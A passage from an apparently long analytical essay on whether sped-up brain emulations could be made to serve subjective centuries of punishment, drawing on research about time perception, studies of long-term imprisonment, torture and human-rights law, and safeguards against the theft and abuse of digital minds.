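| 10 | 50 ms | 500 ms | 1 |
| 15 | 17 ms | 750 ms | 1.5 |
| 20 | None | 1,000 ms | 2 |

Nobody knows the real values of *x* and *y*, or whether there are any gaps at all.

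Speeding up an emulation probably wouldn't produce even the doubling. In the table, each frame stays the same length while more of them fit in. If a computer ran an emulation a million times faster, each frame would shrink from 50 milliseconds to 50 nanoseconds and the gaps would shrink in proportion, so the emulation would still be in pain for half of every second by the clock.

Mogensen's main point is that even if there are gaps between frames of experience, they don't support measuring pain by felt duration. If filling the gaps makes a pain worse, that is because the person spends more clock time in pain. One could object that frames might be instantaneous, in which case adding up their lengths would give no pain at all, and counting the frames would seem more sensible. But someone would have to show that frames really are instantaneous.

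These arguments make a good case that felt duration doesn't matter in itself, at least on the two theories Mogensen considers. They are weaker against the subjective-time view, because more frames don't necessarily mean more subjective time. A film shown at 48 frames a second shows the same events in the same time as one shown at 24. Similarly, a person whose frame rate doubled might see more detail without having more thoughts or experiencing more events. But doubling an emulation's speed doubles its thoughts and events as well as its frames.

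### Animals that see faster

Humans see a flickering light as steady once it flickers about 60 times a second. Biologists call this limit the critical flicker-fusion frequency, and some animals have a much higher one. Mogensen gives 146 flickers a second for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, and 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* reports limits as low as about 7 among more than 70 species.

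Some animals also act very fast. An assassin fly processes an image and prepares to act on it in 6 to 9 milliseconds, while human photoreceptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling the brain. The fly finishes its hunt in about a quarter of a second.

Jason Schukraft, who wrote the Rethink Priorities research, thinks such animals may experience more in a day than humans do. His 70% estimate, mentioned earlier, is the probability that some animals spend at least half their waking lives experiencing time at least twice as fast as some others. He suggests, based on their nerves, behaviour and senses, that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans. He also estimates that this rate varies by no more than a factor of 100 across all animals, with humans roughly in the middle.

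Schukraft thinks the felt duration of pain matters morally in the same way as its felt intensity. The same electric shock may hurt one animal more than another, and its moral importance depends on how much it hurts, not on the strength of the current. Likewise, if the pain of an injury feels longer to a songbird than to a human, the songbird suffers more. In his view, the badness of a pain is its felt intensity multiplied by its felt duration. He adds that every plausible theory of welfare gives some weight to how experiences feel.

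Schukraft separates real differences in experienced time, in which an animal has more subjective moments, from illusions, such as when a boring afternoon seems to drag or a memory misleads. So he and Mogensen agree that believing a pain lasted longer doesn't make it worse. They disagree about whether having more subjective moments does, and Schukraft would persuade Mogensen only if he explained why the number of moments matters.

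The comparison with intensity doesn't quite explain this. The strength of an electric current is easy to set aside because it is a fact about the cause of the pain. Someone could ignore it and still count how long the pain lasts by the clock, which is a fact about the pain itself.

Flicker limits are uncertain evidence of how fast an animal experiences time. Rethink Priorities' *Research summary* gives a 40% chance that flicker limits roughly track the experience of time, and only for animals that live in bright places, rely on sight and behave flexibly. An animal with a high limit might see more frames per second without thinking any faster. Fast reactions are also weak evidence, because small animals' muscles move more quickly and an animal may not be conscious of its reflexes.

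Results from humans give further reason to doubt that flicker limits measure the speed of experience. A thesis by Haarlem found that the limits vary substantially between healthy people but stay stable in each person. If they did measure the speed of experience, two prisoners with the same sentence could serve quite different amounts of subjective time, and no other evidence suggests that they do. Morrow and colleagues also found no link between people's flicker limits and their alpha rhythms, which are supposed to set the frame rate of experience.

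Despite these doubts, Schukraft's work led Rethink Priorities to use flicker limits when deciding how much weight to give the welfare of different species, according to the forum post *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*. That may be reasonable when the alternative is to ignore the possibility that species experience time at different rates, though Schukraft himself calls the research quite speculative.

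Animals are the closest natural comparison to a sped-up emulation, because a whole nervous system may run faster in one species than in another. But if humans are in the middle of a hundredfold range across species, even the fastest animals experience time only about ten times as fast as we do. At that speed, a sentence of 1,000 subjective years would take a century.

### Could a drug make a day feel like a thousand years?

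The pill that Roache imagined in her *Aeon* interview would need an effect far larger than anything in these experiments. To fit a thousand years into 8.8 hours, it would have to stretch time a million times. The table shows how long the sentence would take if somebody could keep up each of the reported effects permanently:

| Source of the effect | Apparent stretching of time | Clock time for 1,000 apparent years |
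|---|---|---|
| Falling into a net | 1.36 times | 735 years |
| Upper end of common laboratory effects | 1.5 times | 667 years |
| An LSD trip that seems to last three days instead of six hours | 12 times | 83 years |
| Accident reports, taken literally | 100 times | 10 years |

The laboratory figure comes from Arstila, who says that people in experiments often overestimate durations by 10 to 50%. The LSD figures illustrate the remark in Schukraft's summary that a trip that lasts an afternoon may seem to go on for days.

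Even the figures in the table are too high, because there is little reason to think the larger effects could last. The hundredfold slowdown comes from emergencies lasting seconds. According to Noyes and Kletti, hospital patients with life-threatening illnesses don't report racing thoughts, so prolonged danger apparently isn't enough to cause them. Arstila also suggests that our sense of normal speed adapts to circumstances. If he is right, a prisoner who took the drug every day would get used to it, and time would stop seeming slow even if the drug kept working.

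It is also unclear whether drugs lengthen experience. Stetson and colleagues mention cocaine and marijuana among the things that distort people's timing of intervals, but this shows only a change in how long people judge an interval to be.

Cooling the body, another of Roache's examples, might even make a prisoner's day seem shorter. If cold slowed the internal clock, the prisoner would count fewer pulses in a day.

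A prison could also make time drag through boredom and misery, but most of the harm would then come from the boredom and misery themselves. On Mogensen's view, the dragging would add to the harm only by making the prisoner feel worse in some other way. On Schukraft's view, it would add nothing if it were only an illusion, as he thinks it is in boredom.

### What an experiment on an emulation could find

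Stetson's test would work much better on an emulation than on a person falling from a tower. An emulation running at a speed factor of 1,000 could read the flickering number through a camera even if it alternated nearly 1,000 times faster than a human can read, provided the camera and display could keep up. Success would be strong evidence that the emulation's perception had sped up, which nobody has shown in a frightened human.

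If the display were part of a virtual world running at the same speed as the emulation, the emulation would score exactly as it had at ordinary speed and give the same answers about its mood, its boredom and how long the afternoon had seemed. The two versions of the test could show how fast the emulation was running and that its experience seemed normal to it. Both sides of the dispute about subjective time already accept those facts, so neither result would settle whether a year of pain is less bad when it is over in 8.8 hours.

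## Studies of long imprisonment and solitary confinement

How suffering changes during confinement determines whether a thousand subjective years is far worse than thirty, as a court imposing that sentence assumes. The later centuries would add little harm if prisoners got used to prison, but they could be the worst if prison wore them down. The nearest evidence comes from people who have spent decades in ordinary prisons.

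### The dispute over adaptation

Psychologists have found that people recover from many misfortunes faster than they expect. *Happiness and Punishment* (Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur, 2009) applies this finding to prison. It cites a study that tracked people who became disabled. Their average well-being fell from 4.8 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 4.1 over the next two years, although their disabilities hadn't changed.

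Some of their evidence about prison compares different people. MacKenzie and Goodstein found that long-term prisoners who had served about 1.3 years reported more anxiety, depression and psychosomatic illness than those who had served about 10.3. Zamble and Porporino followed the same prisoners. Most were depressed or anxious in their first month, but three months later the number in serious distress had fallen by nearly a third. Six years on, their mood had improved further and was within the normal range on at least one scale. But their ratings of their quality of life rose only from 32 to 42 out of 100, which could have been chance. Better conditions may explain some of the improvement.

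Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that lengthening a sentence adds less harm than courts suppose. They argue that the lasting damage comes after release, when former prisoners face unemployment, broken relationships and illness, and that even a short sentence can cause it. Their account suggests that a sped-up sentence would be surprisingly mild, because the prisoner would mostly adapt in the first few subjective years and would return to the same job and marriage that evening, unless the subjective centuries in prison had left them unfit for either.

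Wildeman, Turney and Schnittker (2014), in *The Hedonic Consequences of Punishment Revisited*, tested how imprisonment affects happiness, using interviews with 3,145 fathers in American cities, 204 of whom were in prison or jail at the time. On a four-point scale of life satisfaction, the incarcerated men averaged 2.5, while men who had not been incarcerated in the past two years averaged 3.4. The incarcerated men had already been less happy two years earlier, but after adjusting for that and for factors such as impulsivity, drug use and depression, incarceration was still associated with a drop of 0.52 points. Few of the men seemed resilient. Most of those whose happiness rose during incarceration had been so unhappy beforehand that it could hardly have fallen further.

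Wildeman and colleagues found that men who had been in prison during the previous two years but were now free were no less happy than similar men who hadn't been. This conflicts with Bronsteen and colleagues' claim that the harm lingers after release. It doesn't refute their claim about adaptation, because Wildeman and colleagues had no record of how long each man had been in prison. They could measure the average effect of imprisonment, but not whether the tenth year is easier than the first.

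One of their results was that changes in the men's finances, relationships, parenting and health explained only about 15% of the drop in happiness. Most of the rest presumably came from confinement itself. A sped-up sentence spares the prisoner most of the losses outside prison, but if the same holds for an emulation, this would prevent only a small part of the unhappiness.

Follis, in *Happiness and Abolitionism*, takes the dispute as a reason to stop using time as the main measure of punishment. Courts treat years as a currency for settling an offender's debt, so they assume that five years is a meaningfully heavier punishment than two and a half. If prisoners adapt, the later years punish them less, and a year has no stable value as punishment. Follis adds that courts can impose sentences longer than a human life only because the law treats time in the abstract and ignores that the prisoner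 will die. An emulation could live long enough to serve such a sentence.

### Life sentences in England

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Re-examining the Problems of Long-Term Imprisonment* (Hulley, Crewe and Wright, 2015), which surveyed 294 men in 16 prisons in England. All had received life sentences for murder at 25 or younger, with a minimum term of at least 15 years. Each man rated 39 problems by how often he had them and how hard they were to deal with, both on a scale of one to five. Multiplying the two ratings gave a severity score of up to 25.

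The table shows average scores for men at different points in their minimum terms:

| Problem | First sixth (58 men) | Up to a third (100) | Middle third (86) | Last third (27) | Past the minimum (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing somebody | 19.6 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 10.2 |
| Losing the best years of life | 17.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| Feeling the sentence is unfairly long | 17.1 | 15.0 | 10.8 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
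| Thinking about the time left to serve | 13.7 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 13.2 | 8.2 |
| Mental well-being (several items) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

Most problems were less severe among men further into their sentences, which fits with adaptation. But only 14 of the 39 problems differed significantly in severity, and nearly all of those differences involved the men past their minimum term, who could hope for release. Missing somebody and thinking about the time left differed little in severity between the second and fourth groups. Someone serving a thousand years would still be in the first sixth of the sentence after 166 years, so any relief from being near the end would be centuries away.

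Earlier surveys with the same core questions were smaller but had the same main findings. Richards questioned 22 men in Britain, Flanagan 49 in the United States, and Leigey and Ryder 18 Americans who had no prospect of parole and had served 20 to 37 years. In all three surveys, the men rated suicidal feelings and the fear of going mad among their least severe problems. In the surveys by Richards and by Leigey and Ryder, the problems were also much the same however long the men had served. Richards and Flanagan suspected that some men played down their troubles to appear to be coping.

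The surveys also miss some of the people who cope worst. Hulley and colleagues report that about 200 of just over 1,000 people who met their criteria had been transferred to a hospital under the Mental Health Act during their sentences. A prison survey can't reach those still in hospital or those who have killed themselves.

These comparisons also involve different men at different stages, rather than the same men over time. Of the newest prisoners, 87% said they were not guilty, compared with 30% of those past their minimum term, which probably explains much of the fall in complaints about unfair sentences. The groups may also differ because of age. *Swimming with the Tide* (Crewe, Hulley and Wright, 2016), which draws on interviews with 125 men and 21 women from the same project, gives an average age of 22 for people early in their sentences and 46 for those near the end. Some of what looks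 like adapting to prison may just be growing up. An emulation whose simulated brain never aged might not mellow in the same way.

According to *Experiencing long term imprisonment from young adulthood*, an official summary of the project, the worst problems for these prisoners were missing people outside, particularly parents and children, and feeling that their lives were being lost or wasted. An offender who served a sped-up sentence and was home by evening wouldn't lose the best years of a life outside. But missing a child for a thousand years, without a single visit, would be far worse than anything these prisoners faced.

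### Coping by feeling less

Most of the people Crewe and colleagues interviewed had found ways to live with their sentences. Early on, they fought their situation or dwelt on the past. Later they accepted that their lives would take place in prison and looked for something useful to do there, and one prisoner advised swimming with the tide.

Flanagan, and Leigey and Ryder, took results like these to mean that prisoners learn to manage their problems while staying much the same people. Hulley and colleagues think the coping itself changes them. Men in their interviews described becoming colder, trusting nobody and no longer wanting company. A prisoner quoted by Flanagan also said that "after 12 years, you ain't the same". On this reading, a low score may mean that a prisoner has changed so much that he no longer feels the problem, and Parfit's argument about fading responsibility could apply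 long before year 900.

Crewe's *‘Sedative Coping’, Contextual Maturity and Institutionalization Among Prisoners Serving Life Sentences* (2024) describes "sedative coping", in which prisoners suppress their emotions to get through the sentence and then struggle to recover them after release. Russell Webster's *“Sedative coping” in life sentence prisoners* quotes a man called Mason, who said that prison had left him unable to grieve about anything. Others told the researchers that they had become kinder, calmer and more self-aware, and both kinds of change can happen to the same person.

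If only painful feelings count as punishment, numbness makes a long sentence less severe. But most people would consider losing the ability to grieve, or to feel close to their children, a serious injury. A sped-up prisoner might suffer little in the later centuries and still be badly damaged on release.

A follow-up study should provide better evidence about change over time. Crewe, Hulley and Wright interviewed 120 of the original 146 people again between 2020 and 2023, 100 of them still in prison and 20 released (*Life-Term Imprisonment From Young Adulthood*, 2024). According to the University of Cambridge's *Life imprisonment from young adulthood*, a book on the results should be finished by mid-2027.

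### A mind alone with its thoughts

The English prisoners had company, and their coping partly depended on it. Hulley and colleagues note that experienced lifers teach newcomers to rely on themselves and concentrate on the present. Zamble found that long-term prisoners withdrew from prison social life but kept their emotional ties with people outside. An emulation held alone and running too fast for people outside to visit would have neither kind of support.

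The time-slowing drug that Davies objected to would isolate a prisoner even more completely. Davies assumes in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* that the drug would speed up thinking but not action, so prisoners would be shut in with their own thoughts. If it sped up both, he says, we would be enhancing prisoners rather than punishing them more severely.

The state could do the same to an emulation by speeding up its mind and leaving its surroundings at normal speed. At a speed factor of one million, an emulation that saw through a camera taking 60 frames a second would see each frame for 4.6 hours. If it controlled a robot arm, a half-second movement would seem to last nearly six days. The emulation would be more cut off than a prisoner in a dark cell, who can still pace and hear an answer when they shout.

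A virtual world running at the same speed as the prisoner would solve this problem, but the prisoner could still be alone in it. Greta's copy in "White Christmas" broke down because it had nothing to do for six months, not because its room ran too slowly. Davies's choice between confinement to one's thoughts and enhancement leaves out this case, since a prisoner who can walk around an empty virtual cell at full speed isn't confined to their thoughts and hasn't gained a useful power.

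Solitary confinement is the closest real comparison, and the findings from English prisons may not apply to it. Hulley and colleagues expect prisoners in America's "super-max" units to have notably different experiences, because solitary confinement there is so bleak and restrictive. Some scholars, such as Suedfeld, have written about how prisoners adapt to isolation. According to Crewe and colleagues, O'Donnell describes how it distorts the normal experience of time, though he also thinks that some long-term prisoners flourish. The amount of harm isolation does is therefore uncertain even over periods far shorter than a sped-up sentence would feel, and United Nations rules already prohibit it beyond 15 days.

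Prisoners who do get used to being alone may later struggle to be around others. According to Russell Webster, several released lifers told Crewe's team that they found other people difficult and needed time by themselves, as they had had in their cells. If decades in a prison full of people can have this effect, centuries alone might leave someone unable to live with anybody.

### Adding up a thousand years

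A simple calculation shows how much depends on adaptation. Let one unit be a year of suffering at the level of the first day. If the suffering never changes, a 1,000-year sentence contains 1,000 units. Now suppose instead that it halves every ten years. After *t* years its level is 2^(−*t*/10), and the total is:

∫₀¹⁰⁰⁰ 2^(−*t*/10) d*t* = (10 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−100)) ≈ 14.4

The whole thousand years then contains about as much suffering as 14 years at the starting level. The last column of the table adds a case in between, in which prisoners adapt at the same rate but their suffering never drops below half its starting level.

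| Subjective years served | Suffering stays constant | Suffering halves every ten years | Suffering falls towards half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 14.4 | 57.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 14.4 | 507 |

A judge who replaces thirty years with a thousand therefore makes the total suffering 33 times as great if its intensity stays constant, 24 times as great if the intensity levels off at half its initial level, and only 14% greater if the intensity keeps halving. Someone like Kolber, who thinks experience is part of a punishment's severity, would need to know which of these cases is closest to the truth before calling the sentence proportionate.

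If suffering does keep halving, stopping a sped-up sentence early would prevent little of it. At a speed factor of one million, the first ten years pass in just over five minutes and contain half the suffering. An operator who stopped after half an hour would already have inflicted 98% of it.

In the English scores, suffering seems to level off rather than disappear. The score for missing somebody was 12% lower in the last third of the minimum term than in the first sixth, and the score for losing the best years of life was 26% lower. The early and late scores come from different men, and a score of ten isn't necessarily twice as bad as a score of five, but they show no steady decline to zero. If suffering levelled off at a tenth of its starting level, the total over a thousand years would be 113 units, nearly eight times as much as if it kept halving.

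The suffering could also increase. If isolation wore the prisoner down and the suffering rose steadily to double its initial level by the end, the total would be 1,500 units.

### Beyond a human lifetime

All these calculations extrapolate far beyond the data. The longest-serving man in the surveys had been in prison for 37 years, less than 4% of a 1,000-year sentence. Nobody knows whether a human mind could stay sane for centuries, or what it would remember. Forgetting might help, since a prisoner who no longer remembered home couldn't miss it. But the prisoner might also forget what the sentence was for and that it would end.

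Even a modest risk of breakdown would become a near certainty over 1,000 years. If, very roughly, a fifth of prisoners became seriously mentally ill in every twenty years, the chance of getting through all fifty periods without breaking down would be 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. The true risk probably wouldn't stay constant, because the most vulnerable people tend to break down early. But it would have to fall a long way for most prisoners to reach the end in good mental health.

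Prisoners might also lose hope. The Prison Reform Trust (2025), a British charity, surveyed long-term prisoners about hope and meaning, and says that damage to their relationships, health and prospects of resettlement can affect whether they feel hopeful. Even Sandberg, who expected prisoners to adapt well, told Davies that "hopelessness is a killer". The prisoners in these studies could compare their sentences with a human lifespan, but someone 200 years into a thousand-year sentence would already have served longer than anyone has ever lived, and would have 800 years left.

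An operator who wanted the prisoner to suffer could also prevent adaptation. Bronsteen and colleagues point out that people adapt poorly to things like noise and chronic headaches, so the song that never stops in "White Christmas" is a more effective torment than it may seem. Engineers might try to switch off the emulation's ability to adapt, but they might not know what to change, because psychologists still understand little about how adaptation works.

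An operator could keep an emulation from adapting to prison by saving it on its first day, running it for a month, then loading the saved version and starting again. In Zamble and Porporino's study, distress was worst in the first month, and this prisoner would never get past it. A thousand years served this way would consist of 12,000 first months, and at the start of each the prisoner would believe the sentence had just begun.

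## Law and safeguards against the torture of fast-running minds

The people who wrote today's treaties and constitutions assumed that a day in prison was a calendar day and that anyone who could suffer had a body. Neither assumption holds for an emulation serving a sped-up sentence. Courts could still stretch several existing rules to cover a state that imposed such a sentence. They would have much more trouble with a private captor, partly because the law might not recognise the emulation as a victim and partly because nobody could intervene in time.

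### Torture and lawful punishment

The main treaty on torture is the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984). Article 1 defines torture as severe physical or mental suffering intentionally inflicted on a person for a purpose such as punishment, interrogation or intimidation, with the involvement or acquiescence of a public official. A state that made an emulated prisoner live through 1,000 years of hard labour would easily meet much of this definition, because its officials would be imposing the long experience deliberately, as punishment. Its lawyers would have to argue that the suffering wasn't severe, that the emulation wasn't a person, or that the sentence fell under the exception for suffering "arising only from, inherent in or incidental to lawful sanctions".

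The Convention sets no minimum duration for pain or suffering to count as severe. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), though, the European Court of Human Rights listed the length of the treatment and its physical or mental effects among the factors that make treatment inhuman. A government could cite Mogensen's doubts about subjective time and argue that the treatment lasted less than nine hours. This argument would be of limited help because the effects count too. A prisoner who came out unable to hold a conversation or recognise their own children would be badly damaged, however one measures the pain.

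The exception for lawful sanctions looks like a bigger loophole. If "lawful" meant only lawful under the state's own law, a parliament could legalise any torture by adding it to the criminal code. According to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Convention against Torture*, the clause leaves room for states to try this, but the most widely adopted reading limits it to sanctions that international law also allows. Those would include ordinary imprisonment and the suffering that normally comes with it.

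A state might reply that its sped-up sentence is ordinary imprisonment, and that boredom and homesickness are inherent in prison at any speed. But the speed isn't inherent in prison. The state added it so that the prisoner would suffer for longer. (The exception would fit much better if the state used speed to spare somebody decades, as in the thirty-year sentence that lasts 16 minutes.)

Even a state that won this argument would be bound by Article 16, which has no exception for lawful sanctions and requires states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture. If the sentence did amount to torture, Article 2 would bar the technician who set the speed from using a superior's orders as a justification.

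### Sentences without hope of release

Roache published her post just over three weeks after the European Court of Human Rights ruled on whole life orders, the harshest sentence in English law. In *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom* (July 2013), three murderers serving these sentences complained that they had no real chance of release. Government policy at the time allowed release only for prisoners who were terminally ill or physically incapacitated. The Court's Grand Chamber held by sixteen votes to one that the sentences breached Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading punishment.

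The judges accepted life sentences as such, and accepted that a dangerous murderer may be kept in prison until death. They reasoned that a state needs a legitimate ground for holding somebody, such as punishment, deterrence, public protection or rehabilitation, and that the balance between these grounds can shift over the decades. Without a review, nobody would find out that detention was no longer justified. An unreviewable life term may also become more severe with time, because "the longer the prisoner lives, the longer his sentence". So prisoners must have a prospect of release and know from the start what they have to do to earn it. The Court left the timing of the review to each state, but saw clear support in international practice for holding the first one within 25 years.

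Britain kept its whole life orders. In 2014 the Court of Appeal ruled that the responsible minister had to consider any exceptional change in a prisoner, including progress towards rehabilitation, not just terminal illness. According to the case note *ECtHR* (2017), the Grand Chamber accepted in *Hutchinson v. the United Kingdom* that a whole life order is compatible with Article 3 if domestic law binds the minister's discretion in this way. Prisoners can apply at any time, and judges can review a refusal.

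The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter about long waits for review. In *Bancsók and László Magyar v. Hungary (No. 2)* (2021), it found that a life sentence with no review for forty years was inhuman and degrading. Courthouse News' *Hungary's no-parole life sentences fail European rights test* (2025) reports a similar ruling for another group of Hungarian prisoners.

The Court's reasons apply at least as strongly to a 1,000-year sentence as to a whole life order. The case for punishing someone can change far more in 900 years than in forty, as the story of the reformed conquistador Leon suggests. A state could still claim that the sentence meets all these requirements, because the release date is fixed and a prisoner who will finish by the evening isn't serving a life sentence. If the Court counted subjective years, the first review would be due about 13 minutes into the sentence,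 and forty years would have passed after about 21 minutes.

No human judge could hold a hearing at the emulation's speed, but the operators could pause the emulation for as long as the court needed. With a review every 25 subjective years, a 1,000-year sentence would need 39 hearings. If each took one working day, the whole sentence would take about eight weeks instead of a day, and the prisoner would experience only the hearings as extra time. A state that wanted to respect *Vinter* therefore couldn't claim that the sentence ran too fast for reviews.

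The prisoner could also argue that the sentence was grossly disproportionate, which is a separate breach of Article 3. The Court expects that argument to succeed only on "rare and unique occasions". A thousand years for a crime that usually carries thirty would be a good candidate, if the judges counted the years as the prisoner experiences them.

### Cruel and unusual punishments

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", but American courts seldom use it to shorten an adult's prison term. In *Ewing v. California* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a sentence of 25 years to life under California's three-strikes law for a man who had stolen three golf clubs. In 2015 a Colorado judge sentenced a man who had killed twelve people in a cinema to twelve life terms plus 3,318 years. Nobody has had to decide whether serving 3,318 years in prison is cruel,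 because no human could live that long, but an emulation could.

The emulation's lawyer might be able to argue that a sped-up sentence is "unusual." In *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019), a case about lethal injection, the Supreme Court connected the word with punishments that had long fallen out of use, and sped-up sentences have never been used. But American states have adopted several new methods of execution, and the Court has never struck one down, so novelty alone probably wouldn't be enough.

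*Hutto v. Finney* (1978) is more helpful because it concerns duration. The Court upheld a 30-day limit on punitive isolation in Arkansas, where prisoners in crowded, filthy cells lived on a paste called "grue". It said such conditions might be tolerable for a few days but "intolerably cruel for weeks or months". This reasoning makes sense only if the prisoner experiences those weeks or months.

### Fifteen days in 1.3 seconds

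The clearest numerical limit is on solitary confinement. The *UN Standard Minimum Rules on the Treatment of Prisons (2015 Rev)* (2015), known as the Mandela Rules, define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. They prohibit prolonged solitary confinement, which means more than 15 consecutive days. Shorter periods must be a last resort, as brief as possible and open to independent review. The rules are not a binding treaty, but courts and inspectors often refer to them.

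The table shows how much depends on the choice of clock at a speed factor of one million.

| Limit | Clock time until an emulation passes it, counting subjective time | Subjective time allowed, counting clock time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days of solitary confinement (Mandela Rules) | 1.3 seconds | 41,000 years |
| 30 days of punitive isolation (*Hutto*) | 2.6 seconds | 82,000 years |
| 25 years before a review (*Vinter*) | 13 minutes | 25 million years |
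| 40 years before a review, which is too late (*Bancsók*) | 21 minutes | 40 million years |

If the 15-day limit were measured in clock time, a jailer could legally isolate an emulation running at a million times human speed for 41,000 subjective years. The limit would also be far too strict for slow minds, since an emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would reach it after experiencing less than 22 minutes alone. The rule exists because isolation damages people, and the damage presumably builds up with the time a mind experiences, so counting subjective days is a much better reading. A court could accept this without deciding whether Mogensen is right about pain.

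Clock time suits rules that depend on people outside the simulation. If a prisoner has 28 days to appeal, the lawyer needs 28 ordinary days to prepare. Other duties must be measured in both clock time and the prisoner's own time. Articles 12 and 13 of the United Nations Convention against Torture require a prompt investigation when there are reasonable grounds to suspect torture and a prompt examination of any complaint. If an inspector arrives a day after a complaint, a prisoner running a million times too fast will have waited about 2,738 years. The response can be prompt on both measures only if someone stops the program as soon as a complaint is made.

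Similarly, the Mandela Rules forbid prisons to ban family contact as a disciplinary measure, and allow them to restrict it only for a limited time and for security and order. A prisoner running at high speed has no real family contact unless the operators keep slowing the emulation down for visits. It is also unclear whether another emulation's company would count as "human" contact, though it should if the purpose is to keep the prisoner sane.

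### Whether the law would see a victim

All these protections assume that the emulation is a person. A state that imposed a sped-up sentence would find it awkward to deny this, since the sentence punishes the murderer only if the emulation is the murderer, and therefore a person.

A private captor could say that a digital copy of a person is just a program. So could the police in "White Christmas", who never claim that Joe's copy is Joe. Some American states have come close to writing that position into law. Idaho barred AI from personhood in 2022, along with nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota adopted a definition of "person" in 2023 that leaves AI out, and in 2024 Utah prohibited government bodies in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

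Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient. It would also bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and would hold people responsible for the harm their systems do. The legislators behind these measures seem to have been concerned about legal rights for rivers and companies blaming their software, not about uploaded people. But the Ohio bill defines AI broadly enough to cover any software that simulates humanlike cognitive functions, as an emulation would. Under the laws without such a definition, a judge might or might not decide that an uploaded human counts as artificial intelligence.

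The law would probably treat a person killed by a destructive scan as dead, even if an emulation of them existed. Their heirs would inherit the estate, which might include the emulation's file. A prosecutor might then only be able to charge someone who tortured the emulation with offences such as data theft, unauthorised access to a computer or copyright infringement. The penalties for these depend largely on the owner's losses, and there might not be any.

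The law can protect beings that aren't legal persons. Torturing a dog, for example, is a crime. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) cites the extension of legal protection to animals as a precedent for protecting digital minds. A legislature could therefore ban the torture of emulations without letting them vote or own property. A law like Ohio's would make such a ban hard to enforce, because prosecutors would have to prove cruelty to something that the state has declared incapable of feeling.

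### Mind theft

Hanson expects most emulations to fear "mind theft", in which someone steals a copy of an emulation and runs it. Hanson lists torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments among the likely results, and predicts that mind theft would arouse great moral outrage and much charitable effort. Unlike a kidnapping victim, the original carries on as usual and may never learn of the theft, so no relative reports anyone missing.

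Profit is probably the weakest motive. Hanson argues that competition among copies would push wages down close to the cost of the hardware, leaving little for a slave owner to gain. The motives that remain don't depend on wages:

- Some captors would enjoy it. Players of *The Sims*, a game about simulated households, sometimes kill their characters for fun, but they know that nobody is suffering, and most would presumably stop if they thought otherwise. Some wouldn't, since people also abuse animals and children who plainly can feel. Bradley and Saad argue that a company which released an emulation would wrong it just by exposing it to sadistic or indifferent users.
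- An extortionist could threaten to hurt a copy unless the original paid. Even if the original cared no more about the copy than about a sibling, as Pummer suggests, many people would pay. Paying would be a bad bargain, because the captor could never prove that no further copies existed.
- An interrogator would want what the copy knows. Bradley and Saad imagine a company preparing special editions of its emulation for militaries and totalitarian regimes, and a regime that stole a dissident's file would have an obvious use for it.

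The United Nations definition of torture fits some of these cases well. It includes suffering inflicted on one person to get information from, or to coerce, "a third person", which describes hurting a copy to put pressure on the original. Under Article 15, courts can't use a statement made under torture as evidence, except against the torturer. But the definition requires an official to take part or at least acquiesce. A lone sadist would instead come under ordinary criminal law, where the emulation again needs to count as a victim.

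### Why rescue comes too late

If somebody reported a human captive, the police might arrive in ten minutes. An emulation running at a million times human speed would experience those ten minutes as a 19-year wait.

| Time until help arrives | Wait at a factor of 1,000 | Wait at a factor of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 10 minutes | 7 days | 19 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,738 years |
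| 30 days | 82 years | 82,000 years |

Thirty days would be quick for a real investigation, which has to find the computer, identify its owner and get a warrant. If the captive runs a million times faster than real time, rescuing it within one subjective hour would require acting within 3.6 milliseconds. No human could act that fast, and neither could a computer on the other side of the world, because its signal would take about a tenth of a second to arrive through optical fibre, which is about 28 hours for the captive.

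The police could still catch the captor afterwards, and the prospect of arrest might deter others. Nagin's review suggests that deterrence depends mainly on how likely offenders are to be caught. Capture looks unlikely when nobody has gone missing and the captor can delete the victim. So the useful safeguards work before the torture starts or run on the same machine as the victim.

### Controlling the copies

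The obvious precaution is to keep anyone from obtaining a mind's file. Engineers could encrypt the file or lock it into hardware that runs it without releasing it. Hanson thinks emulations would have many ways to avoid mind theft. But to control all copying, a government would need strong surveillance, which he thinks is hard to manage.

Safeguards against theft need to fail only once, and the failure is permanent because nobody can cancel a stolen mind the way a bank cancels a stolen card. Emulations would also want backups in case of fire or war, but each backup would be another copy that someone could steal. If each storage site has a 1% chance of a break-in over some period, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, with ten sites and about 63% with a hundred.

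### Speed limits

A legal limit on emulation speed seems to address the problem of rescue. If nobody could run an emulation faster than a human brain, a victim whose rescuers took ten minutes to respond would experience at most ten minutes of waiting.

But the captor could use the same hardware to run a million copies at ordinary speed. After ten minutes, the copies would together have suffered for the same 19 years, although none would have suffered for more than ten minutes. Someone who only adds up the total suffering would see no improvement, and would rather limit how much computing power a private person can own.

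A speed limit would also slow down everyone else. Hanson expects a typical emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed, so holding all of them to human speed would slow their work about a thousandfold to hinder a few criminals. A more modest rule could require a special licence for running an emulation at very high speeds, or for running one fast without a monitor.

### Inspecting the computers

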